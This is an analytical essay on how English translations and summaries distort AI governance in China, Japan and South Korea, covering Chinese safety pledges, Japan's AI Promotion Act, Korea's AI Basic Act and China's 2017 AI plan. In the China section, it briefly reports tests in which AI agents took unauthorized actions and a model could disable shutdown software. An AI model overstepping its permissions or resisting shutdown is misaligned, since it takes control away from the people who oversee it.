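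Some foreign analysts give more weight to what Chinese institutions say at home. Like the Chinese commentary on TC260's Framework, a domestic warning about AI is unlikely to be aimed at foreigners, and the official who gives it may have to explain it to colleagues who would rather talk about growth. Singer adds that an idea lasts longer in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots. On this view, a domestic pledge modeled on Seoul could matter more than additional signatures on the Seoul text.

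This has a precedent. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same industry alliance drafted recommendations and a joint pledge on self-discipline. According to Singer, these became a foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. By contrast, Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in global discussions.

But speakers can also have reasons to be insincere with Chinese audiences. The industry ministry guides the alliance that wrote the commitments, so a company may sign just to please the ministry. The China Media Project's doubts about what the companies mean by "safety" apply at least as much to the Chinese text as to the English. And officials know that foreigners translate important domestic statements, sometimes within days.

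Some English statements also carry risks for those who make them. In October 2025 an international statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight leading companies for signatures. A few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed, but the only corporate leader to do so was Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Z.ai. His signature is hard to dismiss as empty talk for foreigners, since the heads of the leading Western companies did not sign.

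Consistency across audiences is therefore better evidence of sincerity than the choice of language. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computer science, helps convene international meetings where participants warn of existential risks from AI. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he predicted that without action "we are going to be eliminated." Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at that year's conference in July about losing control of AI that improves itself. These warnings are better evidence of the two scientists' views than of the government's, but they make it less likely that Chinese concern about loss of control is just a show for foreigners.

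A company can make a safety pledge sincerely and still fail to keep it. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), by a Tsinghua scholar, opens with British tests in which agents built on American models took 19 unauthorized actions. Graders at the Future of Life Institute also found that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI talked about safety more reassuringly than they behaved, and that four leading American developers had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Assessors would be inconsistent if they treated an English-language framework as proof of good practice but dismissed a Chinese pledge as mere words.

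Independent tests are better evidence than either. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (October 2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger controls than earlier versions but could still disable software meant to shut it down.

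## Japan: a law without penalties read as no regulation

Japan's main AI law, usually called the AI Promotion Act in English, carries no penalties, like the Chinese company pledges. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it on May 28, 2025, and it came fully into force on September 1. In *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, Yoshinaga (2025) complains that people have sometimes misunderstood the Japanese approach as "hands-off" regulation. Some English accounts do make the Act sound weaker than the Japanese text does, but others make it sound stronger.

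### A basic law and its bodies

Japanese lawyers describe the Act as a 基本法 (*kihonhō*), a "basic" or "fundamental" law, although the word isn't in its title. A law of this type sets principles and directs the government to make policy, and usually leaves detailed rules to other statutes. A foreigner can't judge from the label how strict a law is, since South Korea's AI statute has the same word in its title and imposes fines. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a Japanese newsletter on the country's AI law, only one of the Act's 28 articles is really addressed to companies.

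Most of the other articles set duties for the government. They create an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with every cabinet minister as a member. The headquarters drafts a Basic Plan for AI, and the Cabinet adopts it. Article 13 directs the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms, and Article 16 directs it to study cases in which AI has violated people's rights and to advise companies on the results.

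*Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, by the American law firm White & Case, slightly understates the rank of the first Basic Plan. It reports that the "Cabinet Office" approved the plan in December 2025, but the Japanese term, 閣議決定, means a decision by the Cabinet itself. The Cabinet Office is an agency that handles the paperwork, so the English makes a commitment by the whole government look like the work of one department.

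### Two verbs in Article 7

Article 7 covers any business that develops, provides or uses AI. These businesses are to "endeavor" (努める, *tsutomeru*) to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries. They also "must cooperate" (協力しなければならない, *kyōryoku shinakereba naranai*) with the measures of national and local governments.

The provision on using AI is what Japanese lawyers call a 努力義務, or duty to endeavor, so a company that tries to use AI and gives up has met it. The duty to cooperate is firmer, because a company that refuses has breached it, even though nobody can fine the company. One Asia Lawyers warns that such a company could receive official guidance under Article 16.

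The drafters chose the firmer verb on purpose. In January 2025 notes for the government's legal reviewers, the Cabinet Office explained that companies connect research with society, so the law should explicitly require their cooperation. Under Articles 6 and 8, research institutes and citizens only have to "endeavor to cooperate." The Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸) also stated the companies' duty with the firmer verb in a one-page Japanese summary of the Act.

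The official translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), keeps this distinction. Other English accounts vary. They include the White & Case alert, a post by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act* by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), and *AI Regulation in Japan* by the legal directory Chambers.

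| Source | The duty to cooperate in English | Compared with the Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese Law Translation | "must cooperate with the measures" | Accurate |
| Chambers | "requires" businesses "to co-operate" | Accurate |
| White & Case | "must also comply with any policies" | Too strong, since cooperating becomes obeying |
| FPF | "endeavor to cooperate" | Too weak, and the wording the Act uses for citizens |
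| Baker McKenzie | "encourages cooperation" | Too weak as a translation, but close to the practical effect |

FPF puts the Japanese term 努力義務 beside its version, so a reader who knows some Japanese might trust it. FPF notes at the end that its summary relies on a machine translation and may contain inaccuracies. The Japanese title that FPF prints ends in 法律案要綱, "outline of the bill," so the software may have translated an outline instead of the Act. An early draft probably didn't cause the error, because the January 2025 draft already had "must cooperate."

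Baker McKenzie's use of "encourages" has a different explanation. Two lawyers in the firm's Tokyo office wrote the post, and they would have understood the Japanese verb. They were summarizing a duty that carries no fine, and "encourages" describes that fairly. But an English reader can't tell whether the lawyers are translating the Act or judging its force.

It is also unclear how much cooperation the Act demands. Taylor Wessing (2025) told clients that cooperation includes following guidelines and taking part in government surveys. A duty to answer a survey is easy to picture, but a duty to follow guidelines is harder, because the government describes its AI guidelines as voluntary. Cooperating with them can hardly mean obeying every line. White & Case's "comply" obscures this uncertainty.

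### What readers of the English Act miss

The official translation is dated August 22, 2025, 79 days after the government promulgated the Act. But the database page's history gives January 30, 2026, and White & Case's alert, which covers events up to late December, described the Act as available only in Japanese. The translation therefore probably went online almost eight months after promulgation. Most of the early English commentary was published before then.

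The English translation is also rough in places. One clause commits the government to review "the extent to which this Act is in effect," which is puzzling, since a law is either in effect or not. One Asia Lawyers' Japanese account makes clear that the government will review how the Act is working and take further measures if necessary. The English wording makes it easy to overlook that this clause is the Act's built-in route to stricter rules.

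The larger omissions are in the Japanese Act as well as its English translation. Neither version mentions foreign companies. According to Taylor Wessing, an interim report by the government's expert group had recommended covering them on the same terms as Japanese companies. On April 8, 2025, the responsible minister told the lower house that the law would apply to foreign businesses serving Japanese companies or citizens, for example by developing or offering AI in Japanese. Guidelines issued that December confirmed this in a note. An American developer who read only the Act, in either language, could reasonably have thought it didn't apply to them.

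Foreign companies had an early chance to learn about the policy. They or their Japanese subsidiaries made up about a quarter of the 38 organizations that commented on the draft interim report, according to the Cabinet Office's tally. A company with an office in Tokyo can follow the debate in Japanese, but a researcher comparing national laws from abroad usually has only the English statute.

The government's plans for naming companies are harder to trace. Jiji Press' *悪質事業者名を公表 AI法案、罰則見送り* (2025), a news agency report from January 20, cited officials who planned to let the government publish the names of businesses behind malicious uses of AI. The Act doesn't explicitly include this power. Article 16 directs the government to provide guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures." The Cabinet Office notes from the same month explain that these measures could include public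 warnings about cases that might violate people's rights, but they don't mention naming companies.

According to Taylor Wessing, the government said during the Diet debate that it would give administrative guidance to businesses that use AI maliciously, or publicly warn about types of harmful AI services or name particular ones. Administrative guidance is an official request that a company change its conduct, which the company can legally refuse. Naming a harmful service is also narrower than publishing a list of companies that break the rules.

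English accounts blur these sources. FPF uses the heading "Name and Shame" Enforcement, though it attributes the idea to Japanese news reports. Chambers goes further and says, right after citing Article 16, that the government may name violators. Article 16 doesn't mention naming, but Chambers may turn out to be correct because the phrase "other necessary measures" is broad enough to allow it. Clifford Chance's *Still no fines, still no mandates* (2026) points out that the December guidelines don't mention naming either.

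A lower house committee also adopted a resolution to accompany the bill in April 2025. Such resolutions have no legal force, but they record what legislators expect of the government. This one asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and goals. It also asked the government to study effective measures against companies that ignore official guidance on serious risks, and to consider binding rules if existing laws and guidelines can't handle a new danger. None of these requests appears in the Act, so someone judging Japan's interest in AI safety from the Act's translation would miss them.

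### Guidelines and plans that keep changing

Most of the practical expectations for companies are in guidelines. The communications and industry ministries published the AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, merging three older documents. They revised the guidelines in November 2024, in March 2025 (version 1.1) and on March 31, 2026 (version 1.2). The latest version adds the risks of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and of "physical AI" such as robots.

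Even Japanese readers find the guidelines hard to use. At an expert meeting in November 2025, the industry ministry admitted that they had become too long and promised to make them more usable. It also noted that inquiries from abroad were increasing. The ministry planned to clarify terms with more than one meaning, which would help translators too.

The Act added two more layers. On December 19, 2025, the AI Strategic Headquarters issued general guidelines under Article 13, which ask companies to do the following:

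- manage AI risks with the involvement of senior executives
- explain where training data and outputs come from, within reason
- guard against criminal misuse and work on ways to mark AI-generated content
- plan for breakdowns
- consider the people and companies whose data they use

The first Basic Plan followed four days later. On July 14, 2026, the Cabinet replaced it with a second plan, which promises more agile investigations under Article 16 and continuous review of the rules, including the Act itself.

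English versions of some of these documents seem to have appeared quickly. White & Case marks several of its links as Japanese only, but not those to version 1.1 of the business guidelines, the December guidelines or the first Basic Plan, so all three were probably available in English by early 2026, the December documents within weeks. Two of the three are already out of date. Version 1.1 lacks the new material on agents, and the first Basic Plan lasted less than seven months. The government intends to revise the plan every year for now, so a translation that took as long as the Act's would be current for only a few months.

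Inconsistent titles make the guidelines harder to find. White & Case calls the December document the "AI Utilization Guidelines," while Chambers calls it the "Guidelines for Appropriateness." The communications ministry had already published "AI Utilization Guidelines" in 2019, one of the three documents merged into the business guidelines. Someone who searches for White & Case's title could easily find the 2019 document instead.

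The Japan AI Safety Institute, which develops methods for evaluating AI, is easier for foreigners to follow because it has published English versions of its guides to AI safety evaluation and red-teaming. These guides are closer to the technical work of Western safety institutes than anything in the Act. They are voluntary, and the Act doesn't require any company to test its models before release.

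### How a voluntary guideline can bind

Ignoring a guideline can still create legal risk in Japan, partly because company directors have personal responsibilities. If an AI system causes serious harm, Clifford Chance expects that having followed the December guidelines would count in the directors' favor in any assessment of whether they fulfilled their duties to the company. A board that ignored the guidelines would find it harder to show that it had been careful. In April 2026 the industry ministry also published a guide to how existing civil law applies when AI harms someone, which lawyers can use in such cases.

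Government purchasing is a second reason for companies to follow the business guidelines, since those that want to sell to a ministry can't treat the principles as optional. In May 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's digital services, issued rules for buying and using generative AI. According to Yoshinaga, these rules apply the guidelines' principles throughout government procurement and contracts.

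In a post, Baker McKenzie gives an even clearer example from agriculture. The farm ministry's guidelines on AI and data contracts are not law, but when farmers buy smart equipment with government subsidies, their service contracts must comply with the guidelines. The firm borrows the term "semi-hard law" for such arrangements.

Sector regulators also have binding powers. Firms that use high-speed trading algorithms must register and manage their risks under Japan's financial law. The Road Traffic Act allows highly automated driving only under certain conditions. Police have arrested people for using generative AI to create ransomware or distribute obscene images, under laws not written for AI. In February, the financial, privacy, competition and consumer authorities sent observers to a communications ministry meeting on AI governance (総務省, 2026). These authorities follow the discussions,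 though their attendance doesn't prove that they enforce the guidelines.

Yoshinaga puts more weight on the relationship between government and industry. Companies often help write guidelines as members of official commissions, which makes the guidelines awkward to ignore later. They also fear damaging their reputation, losing government support, or facing stricter laws. This is plausible, but Yoshinaga offers little evidence of how many companies comply, beyond saying that many technology firms already followed the earlier guidelines.

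### Is "hands-off" a translation error?

The English sources give only limited support to the claim that foreigners misread Japan's law. All the law firms correctly report that the Act has no penalties, and several warn clients not to ignore it. Clifford Chance's title, "Still no fines, still no mandates," sounds dismissive, but the text explains the risk to directors. FPF comes closest to the misreading. It writes that the Act "does not impose any direct obligations on private actors," after describing cooperation as a direct obligation on businesses earlier in the same article.

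Japanese readers make the same mistake. One Asia Lawyers wrote its newsletter for Japanese companies, with the stated aim of correcting the belief that they need not act because Japan has no hard law on AI. Those companies can read every guideline in the original, so if they also conclude that the Act doesn't matter, translation can't be the main cause.

The Japanese government has also encouraged this impression. Ministers advertised the Act as a way to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, so a foreign investor who heard them and expected light regulation had understood them correctly.

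### Is the law simply weak?

Some of the best evidence that the Act is weak comes from Japan. The lower house committee requested a study of measures against companies that ignore guidance, which suggests it doubted that the existing ones were enough. In a 2023 survey that the Cabinet Office (内閣府) cited in support of the bill, 77 percent of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, and only 13 percent thought current rules made it safe to use. The government responded with a law that has no penalties. Yoshinaga, who defends the Japanese model, concedes that it depends on trust and voluntary compliance, and that the government may need stronger rules if these fail.

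Foreigners who call the Act unenforceable are describing a deliberate choice by its drafters. In their notes, the drafters reasoned that international norms don't require countries to impose binding rules on their citizens, so non-binding guidelines were an acceptable way to implement those norms.

The informal pressures are also likely to have the least effect on the companies that matter most for frontier AI. The committee's resolution acknowledges that most generative AI services used in Japan are foreign. A Japanese manufacturer that depends on ministries for contracts and goodwill has good reason to follow a guideline, but an American or Chinese developer offering its model over the internet may have no Japanese subsidies to lose and no seat on a commission. Yoshinaga argues that foreign companies could also face restrictions or closer supervision, but doesn't identify a law that would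 allow this. The Japanese and English texts of the AI Promotion Act are equally clear that it gives the government no power to order a dangerous model off the market.

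## South Korea: the binding details lie outside the translated statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since January 22, 2026. Unlike Japan's AI law, it allows fines, though the maximum is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the Act, can also order a company to correct or suspend a service.

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of duties. Companies that offer generative AI or "high-impact" AI, which covers fields such as healthcare, hiring and energy, must tell users about it and label generative AI's output. Companies with very large models must assess risks, monitor safety incidents and report to the ministry. Companies that offer high-impact AI must also manage risks, prepare explanations of the AI's results, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records.

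The Korea Legislation Research Institute has translated the statute, but most of the thresholds and exceptions are in the enforcement decree, which the president signed on January 21 and which doesn't appear to have an English version. The ministry also issued five guidelines in Korean as the Act took effect. A foreign reader may therefore learn what kinds of duties exist but not which companies owe them.

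### "Framework" or "basic," "high-impact" or "high-risk"

The Act imposes duties on companies directly, but neither "framework act" nor "basic act" makes this clear. "Framework act," which CSET defends in its translator's note, leads readers to expect an outline that later rules will complete. The decree does supply such rules, but readers could also conclude that companies have no duties until another law is passed. "Basic act" sounds rudimentary, or, to readers who know the Japanese law, free of penalties.

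The translation "high-risk," used by Min and the American law firm Cooley, is more misleading because Korean lawmakers had replaced that term. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, an article in a Columbia University law review, reports that they changed "high-risk AI" to "high-impact AI" (고영향, *goyeonghyang*) in late 2024, while merging 19 bills into one. The new term drew partly on a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025.

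The European rules for high-risk AI give separate duties to the company that builds a system and the company that uses it, but the Korean statute applies its high-impact duties to a single category, the "AI business operator." Unlike the EU rules, the Korean statute bans no uses of AI. Cooley does warn that the Korean types of operator don't match the European ones, and it uses "high-impact" in its detailed discussion.

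Koreans find the term 고영향 AI ("high-impact AI") strange too. In the column *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, Lee Geun-woo (2026), a lawyer at the Seoul firm Yoon & Yang, writes that newcomers can't tell whether it means dangerous AI, applies only to big companies, or covers AI that a company buys from someone else. In the last paragraph, Lee switches terms and tells companies to look for 고위험 ("high risk") in their own systems.

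Treating the two terms as equivalent may soon cause problems. Ahn (안, 2026) reports in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* that lawmakers led by Kim Seong-won proposed in August 2026 to let the state designate AI models that threaten national security as "high-risk AI models". If the bill passes, the Act will contain both terms with different meanings.

The phrase "AI-vulnerable groups," which MLex reported is defined in the revised decree of July 2026, also misleads, even in a literal translation. In the Act, it means people who have difficulty using AI products, as the Korean law firm Shin & Kim explains in *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), but in English it sounds like people whom AI might harm. The draft of the revised decree included job seekers, farmers and fishers in these groups.

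### The computing threshold and the suspended fines

The decree applies the safety duties to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). According to Park, a system must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose a risk of broad and significant effects on life, safety or basic rights. Cooley mentions only the computing threshold. When Park wrote, in early 2026, no Korean model had reached that threshold, and probably only a few American models had.

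Min gave the threshold in operations "per second," but the threshold is a total number of operations. A computer running at the speed Min gave would reach that total in one second.

Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act*, an entry in an English-language tracker, contains a worse error. It reports that the final decree left out all the draft's provisions on transparency, safety and enforcement, and marks the decree "rejected." This is almost certainly wrong, because Park cites Articles 23, 24, 27 and 29 of the final decree on these subjects. The error may have come from reading only the supplementary provisions at the end of the Korean text, since the entry describes nothing else. A second entry, Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines*, describes safety guidelines that the ministry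 issued a day later under the decree that the first entry marks as rejected.

The ministry has also suspended fines for at least a year. In the meantime it will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. Lee Geun-woo reminds companies that their duties still apply.

English readers could confuse this grace period with an earlier delay. A December 2024 press release from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024), in the English version on a Korean government website, also mentions a "one-year grace period," but it means the wait before the Act took effect. The same English version gives the date of the Assembly vote as "1226(neck)" because 목, the Korean abbreviation for Thursday, is also the word for "neck."

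### Who must protect whom

Four institutions drafted the five guidelines. The National Information Society Agency wrote the one on how to decide whether AI is high-impact. The Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, wrote the two on transparency and the duties of high-impact operators. The AI Safety Institute wrote the safety guideline, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute wrote the one on impact assessments.

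The details outside the statute have their largest effect on how companies and people are classified. The statute recognizes two kinds of operator: companies that develop and provide AI, and companies that use another company's AI to provide products or services. A "user" is someone who receives such a product or service. An "affected person" is anyone the AI affects, whether or not they use it.

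Park explains the result with a hiring tool. Company A develops it, company B resells it, company C uses it to choose staff, and D applies to C for a job. European law gives duties to A and C and protects D. Under the ministry's guidelines, A and B are operators and C is a user, so the duty to protect users requires the software companies to protect the employer. D is an affected person. The Act itself protects affected people only through impact assessments, which operators need only "endeavor" to carry out. The guidelines do recommend considering people like D, which Park thinks adds to the confusion.

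A reader of the English statute would probably get C wrong. Cooley calls the second kind of operator an "AI utilization business operator" and Eichen calls it an "AI-using business operator", and both names seem to describe an employer that uses AI to hire. But Park writes that the Korean term was also thought to cover such employers until the ministry decided otherwise. The translations are accurate, but the reader also needs the guideline.

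The guidelines also narrow the high-impact category. AI must fall in one of the statute's listed areas and have serious enough effects, and the second test depends partly on how much a human is actually involved. In hiring, this leaves mainly fully automated decisions. The ministry has acknowledged that few existing uses qualify apart from highly automated self-driving cars, and the decree exempts those from some or all of the duties if they comply with the laws for their own sector. An English reader who relies only on the statute's long list of areas will greatly overestimate how much AI the Act covers today.

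Korean experts, who can read the guidelines in the original, haven't settled these questions either. Lee Kwang-wook (2026), another Yoon & Yang lawyer, explains in the column *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* that a company doesn't become an operator just by using AI for internal work. Two weeks later Lee Geun-woo wrote that a car-parts maker that screens applicants with AI falls within the hiring area, but didn't say that such a company might count as a user. Busan Ilbo (2026), a newspaper, reported that a big-business federation asked for changes in October because, in its view, the Act regulates in-house AI like services for customers. Kim (김, 2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, reports that a lawyer at another large firm complained in November that it was still unclear who owed which duty.

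Translation into Korean also causes problems. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology lobby, submitted comments on the draft decree in Korean (CCIA 2025). It wanted "user" to mean only the end user, but its translation uses 사용자 where the Act uses 이용자. Both can mean "user," but 사용자 also means "employer" in Korean labor law, which could confuse readers in a dispute over whether employers count as users.

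### A foreign chatbot, read twice

Suppose an American company offers a chatbot that writes text and makes pictures. The company trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations, has no office in Korea, and averaged 1.5 million daily Korean users from last October to December. The table compares what its lawyers would learn from the statute's English translation with what they would learn from the decree and guidelines as Park describes them.

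| Issue | English statute alone | With the decree and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Telling users about AI | Notify them in advance | A notice in the terms of use or on the screen is enough |
| Answers and pictures inside the app | Indicate that AI generated them | A logo or a line of text in the interface is enough |
| Pictures that users download | Indicate that AI generated them, and do so clearly if they look real | Add a visible mark, or a machine-readable one with at least one visible or audible notice. Realistic fakes need a mark that people can perceive |
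| Safety duties | Apply above an unstated amount of computing | The model is over the threshold, so the duties apply if it also meets the two other criteria |
| Representative in Korea | Required above unstated thresholds | Required, because the company has over 1 million users |
| High-impact duties | Check whether they apply | Still unclear for a general-purpose model |
| Fines | Up to 30 million won | Suspended until at least January 2027 |

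If the lawyers read only the statute, they might label every answer separately when they don't have to, and fail to appoint the representative the company needs. The decree makes some duties lighter and others definite, so the lack of an English translation doesn't consistently make the law look harsher or milder. The lawyers would have the same trouble if they read only the statute in Korean, but a Korean colleague could look up the decree.

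English summaries fill part of the gap. Cooley, Eichen and Min all give the revenue and user thresholds for appointing a representative. None mentions the decree's fourth trigger, a previous fine under the Act, which would matter to a smaller company.

The high-impact row stays open because the guidelines don't settle whether a general-purpose model counts as high-impact when someone else puts it to a sensitive use. The presidential council on AI strategy has told the ministry to exclude such models explicitly. The Seoul Shinmun (서울신문) reports in *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) that the ministry is revising its high-impact AI guidelines and aims to finish in January 2027, or by midyear at the latest.

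Other companies' duties also depend on how they use the chatbot. If a Korean online shop builds the American model into its customer service, Lee Kwang-wook would count the shop as an operator, which must tell its customers about the AI. If the shop's staff only use the model to summarize internal documents, that use alone doesn't make the shop an operator.

### Flaws that a faithful translation keeps

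Some oddities in the English translation are also in the Korean original. Article 31 requires operators to notify "users" that a service runs on AI. Someone who opens a chatbot already knows this, and the person who needs the warning is the one who later sees a fake picture. The Korean also says "user," though a careful foreign reader might suspect a mistranslation of "affected person." Changing the word in English would hide a defect in the law.

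Park identifies several such defects:

- Two paragraphs of Article 31 impose largely overlapping duties to label AI output, which Park attributes to a drafting error.
- The labeling rules don't apply to end users, who make most deepfakes.
- Article 34 requires a plan for "user protection" where, in Park's view, the people who need protection are those affected by the AI.
- The statute doesn't divide duties among developers, resellers and the companies that use AI.

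Legislators knew the bill was unfinished. In December 2024 the chairman of the Assembly's judiciary committee proposed passing it first and amending it later, comparing this to setting off "with the passenger doors open."

The ministry then tried to fix the text through the decree and guidelines. For example, it distinguishes between content that stays inside an app and content that leaves it, which brings the labels closer to the people a fake might deceive. Park doubts that all of these fixes are lawful. The statute requires notice in advance, and a sentence in the terms of use may not qualify. The guidelines don't bind courts, so our American company could follow them exactly and still lose a case. Eichen calls the new material "interpretive rather than legally binding," which is true of the guidelines but not of the decree.

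Park has a stake in the debate over the Act. Park advised the ministry against copying the European model in 2021, sits on the presidential council that now wants the Act amended, and led the drafting of a proposal that became a prototype for the council's plan. Some of the "errors" are policy disagreements, such as the complaint that one law shouldn't cover every industry.

The criticism about users is stronger because people with other aims share it. Civic groups that want a stricter law demanded protection for citizens affected by AI in the title of their September 2025 statement. The conservative lawmaker Ahn Cheol-soo has also proposed a bill in response to the overlap in the labeling rules, which would have developers add machine-readable marks and service companies add visible ones.

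### Strict European-style law, or "all roar, no bite"?

Early English-language assessments made the Act sound strict. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* described South Korea as the second country, after the EU, to enact "a comprehensive regulatory law" on AI. The US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act* used almost the same words. Both covered the statute before the decree existed. A Cooley client note from late January 2026 also grouped the Act with the EU's. It relied on the statute and the official notice of the draft decree, and treated the final decree as still to come, although the president had signed it days earlier.

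Min's opposite verdict, "all roar, no bite," rests on the draft decree of September 2025. Much of Min's assessment has held up, including the points about tiny fines, the high computing threshold and the relief for companies that only use AI. But Min expected a "multi-year" suspension of fines, and the ministry has so far promised at least one year.

Min's description of the law as an empty shell also fits some companies much better than others. The ministry's guideline lists 23 duties for high-impact AI. According to Park's table, 21 apply to developers and 19 to companies that provide services using others' AI, including resellers, many of which are startups. A startup that sells a hiring tool therefore has most of these duties, while an employer that buys it has almost none. The small size of the fine also matters less because the ministry can suspend the service.

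The decree seems to have changed how the export advisers describe the law. The International Trade Administration's newer *South Korea AI Basic Act* covers the Act and the decree together and describes them as combining industrial promotion with "baseline obligations." It still advises American companies to check their compliance before launch. This account is closer to the Korean texts than either of the rival assessments.

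However, someone who reads only the statute need not conclude that the law is strict. Before the decree, Yang Seung-yeop (2025) concluded in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, a Korean article on AI and social security, that the Act mixes European protection of rights with American promotion of industry and leans toward promotion. More of the Act's provisions promote AI than regulate it. Foreign lawyers have little reason to discuss research subsidies with their clients, so English summaries focus on the duties and make the law look more European than it is.

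### Pressure from both sides since January

The day after the Act took effect, four Korean civic groups said it disregarded citizens' safety and human rights. They had wanted the law to prohibit some uses of AI, as the EU does. The National Human Rights Commission had opposed any delay in enforcement and asked for a stronger decree.

Companies mostly complain that they don't know what to do. By September the ministry's support desk had received 461 online inquiries, 212 of them about transparency (Cho [조], 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'*).

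The amendments passed so far concern promoting AI more than safety. The Assembly approved a set in December 2025, and the last of them took effect on July 21, 2026, along with the revised decree. They encourage public agencies to buy AI and support people who have trouble using it.

Lawmakers introduced nine more bills between June 22 and August 3. Besides the proposals on high-risk models and labeling, one would make operators set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Another would extend the high-impact category to AI that assigns work or manages staff. In November the presidential council decided that the government should amend the Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones, except in defense and security, which the Act doesn't cover (Kim (김, 2026), *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선*).

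The suspension of fines may last longer than English accounts suggest. In December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked the government to extend it beyond January, arguing that the ministry still hadn't settled the detailed criteria. The newspaper ETNews (2026) reported that small companies and startups also felt unprepared, and that the government had not yet decided whether to grant the extension.

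## Effects on forecasts of a US-China race

Many Americans who want to build AGI quickly argue that otherwise China will build it first. A government that misreads China's intentions could therefore do more harm than a company that misreads South Korea's AI law and labels too many pictures or appoints a representative too late. Forecasts of a US-China race depend on what Chinese leaders want, what Chinese laboratories can do and how much money the laboratories have. Translation mostly affects judgments of what the leaders want.

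### "The world's primary" center, or "a major center"?

The State Council's 2017 plan sets goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and foreigners mostly quote the 2030 goal, which is for Chinese AI to reach world-leading levels and for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心 (literally "world *zhuyao* AI innovation center"). The adjective *zhuyao* (主要) can mean "main" or "major." Chinese also has no articles, so an English translator has to decide whether China will be *the* center or *a* center.

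English readers got several accounts of China's AI plan in the summer of 2017. DigiChina's full translation, which later writers often cite, came out 12 days after the plan. The Chinese business news service Caixin Global covered the plan in *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017). Mcdonald (2017) quoted the goal directly in the Associated Press article *China announces goal of AI leadership by 2030*. Elsa Kania, an analyst of Chinese military technology, wrote *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* for The Diplomat.

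| Source | The 2030 goal | Headline or subtitle |
|---|---|---|
| DigiChina | "the world's primary AI innovation center" | None beyond the plan's own title |
| Caixin Global | "a major center for AI innovation, technology and applications" | "World Leader in AI by 2025" |
| Mcdonald | "a principal world center for artificial intelligence innovation" | "AI leadership by 2030" |
| The Diplomat | the "premier global AI innovation center" | "the world leader in the field by 2030" |

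Kania was also one of DigiChina's translators. The group's joint analysis, *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), uses "primary" in the introduction and "premier" in Kania's section.

"A major center" is probably the closest translation. Chinese writers often use 主要 for members of a group, as in 主要国家 ("major countries"), and the drafters could have written 首要 or 第一 if they had meant number one. In 2021, a party journal posted an article by Xi with a similar phrase in its title, about becoming a 世界主要科学中心. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, translated this phrase as "a Major Scientific Center" in an endnote to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). "Primary" is a fair dictionary equivalent, but "the world's primary center" sounds as if there can be only one.

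The adjective does not matter very much, because the rest of the sentence is ambitious in any translation. The plan called for Chinese AI to keep pace with advanced world levels by 2020, for some of it to lead the world by 2025, and for China to have world-leading theory, technology and applications by 2030. DigiChina and the AP both left out the word 总体 ("overall") before the 2030 level, but leading the world overall would still be a remarkable achievement. The plan also said China would be "occupying the commanding heights of AI technology." Caixin's story has the best translation of the adjective but omits the world-leading level for 2030, so its readers could easily have underestimated the plan.

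Some errors in coverage of the plan were more serious than any problem with the phrase itself. Caixin's headline moved the date for world leadership up to 2025, when the drafters expected China to lead only in "some technologies and applications." The plan's 2030 target for AI-related industries was 10 trillion yuan, which The Diplomat reported as "$10 trillion," with the correct figure of $1.48 trillion in parentheses.

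### From a goal to "dominance"

Later writers replaced "center" with "leader." *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the goal as "being the global leader in AI technology by 2030." *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) says China "claims to be the 'world leader in AI' in 2030" and cites a 2018 source called Abacus instead of the plan. Both works warn against talk of an AI race, but both repeat a stronger version of the goal than the Chinese text supports.

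The claim that China wants to dominate AI has a different origin, at least in the case of the USCC, which inferred it from Chinese industrial policy as a whole. The commission's *2024 Report to Congress* lists AI with aviation, batteries and robotics among the industries in which China seeks "global dominance." But when the commission describes the 2017 plan, citing the Chinese original, it writes only that China wanted to become "a leader" by 2030.

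China's battery industry lends that inference some support. After years of subsidies, Chinese firms made 77 percent of the world's battery cathodes and 92 percent of its anodes in 2023. A foreigner who had dismissed the early battery plans as bureaucratic boasting would have been badly wrong. The analogy with AI is looser because AI depends on advanced chips, and the USCC cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced ones.

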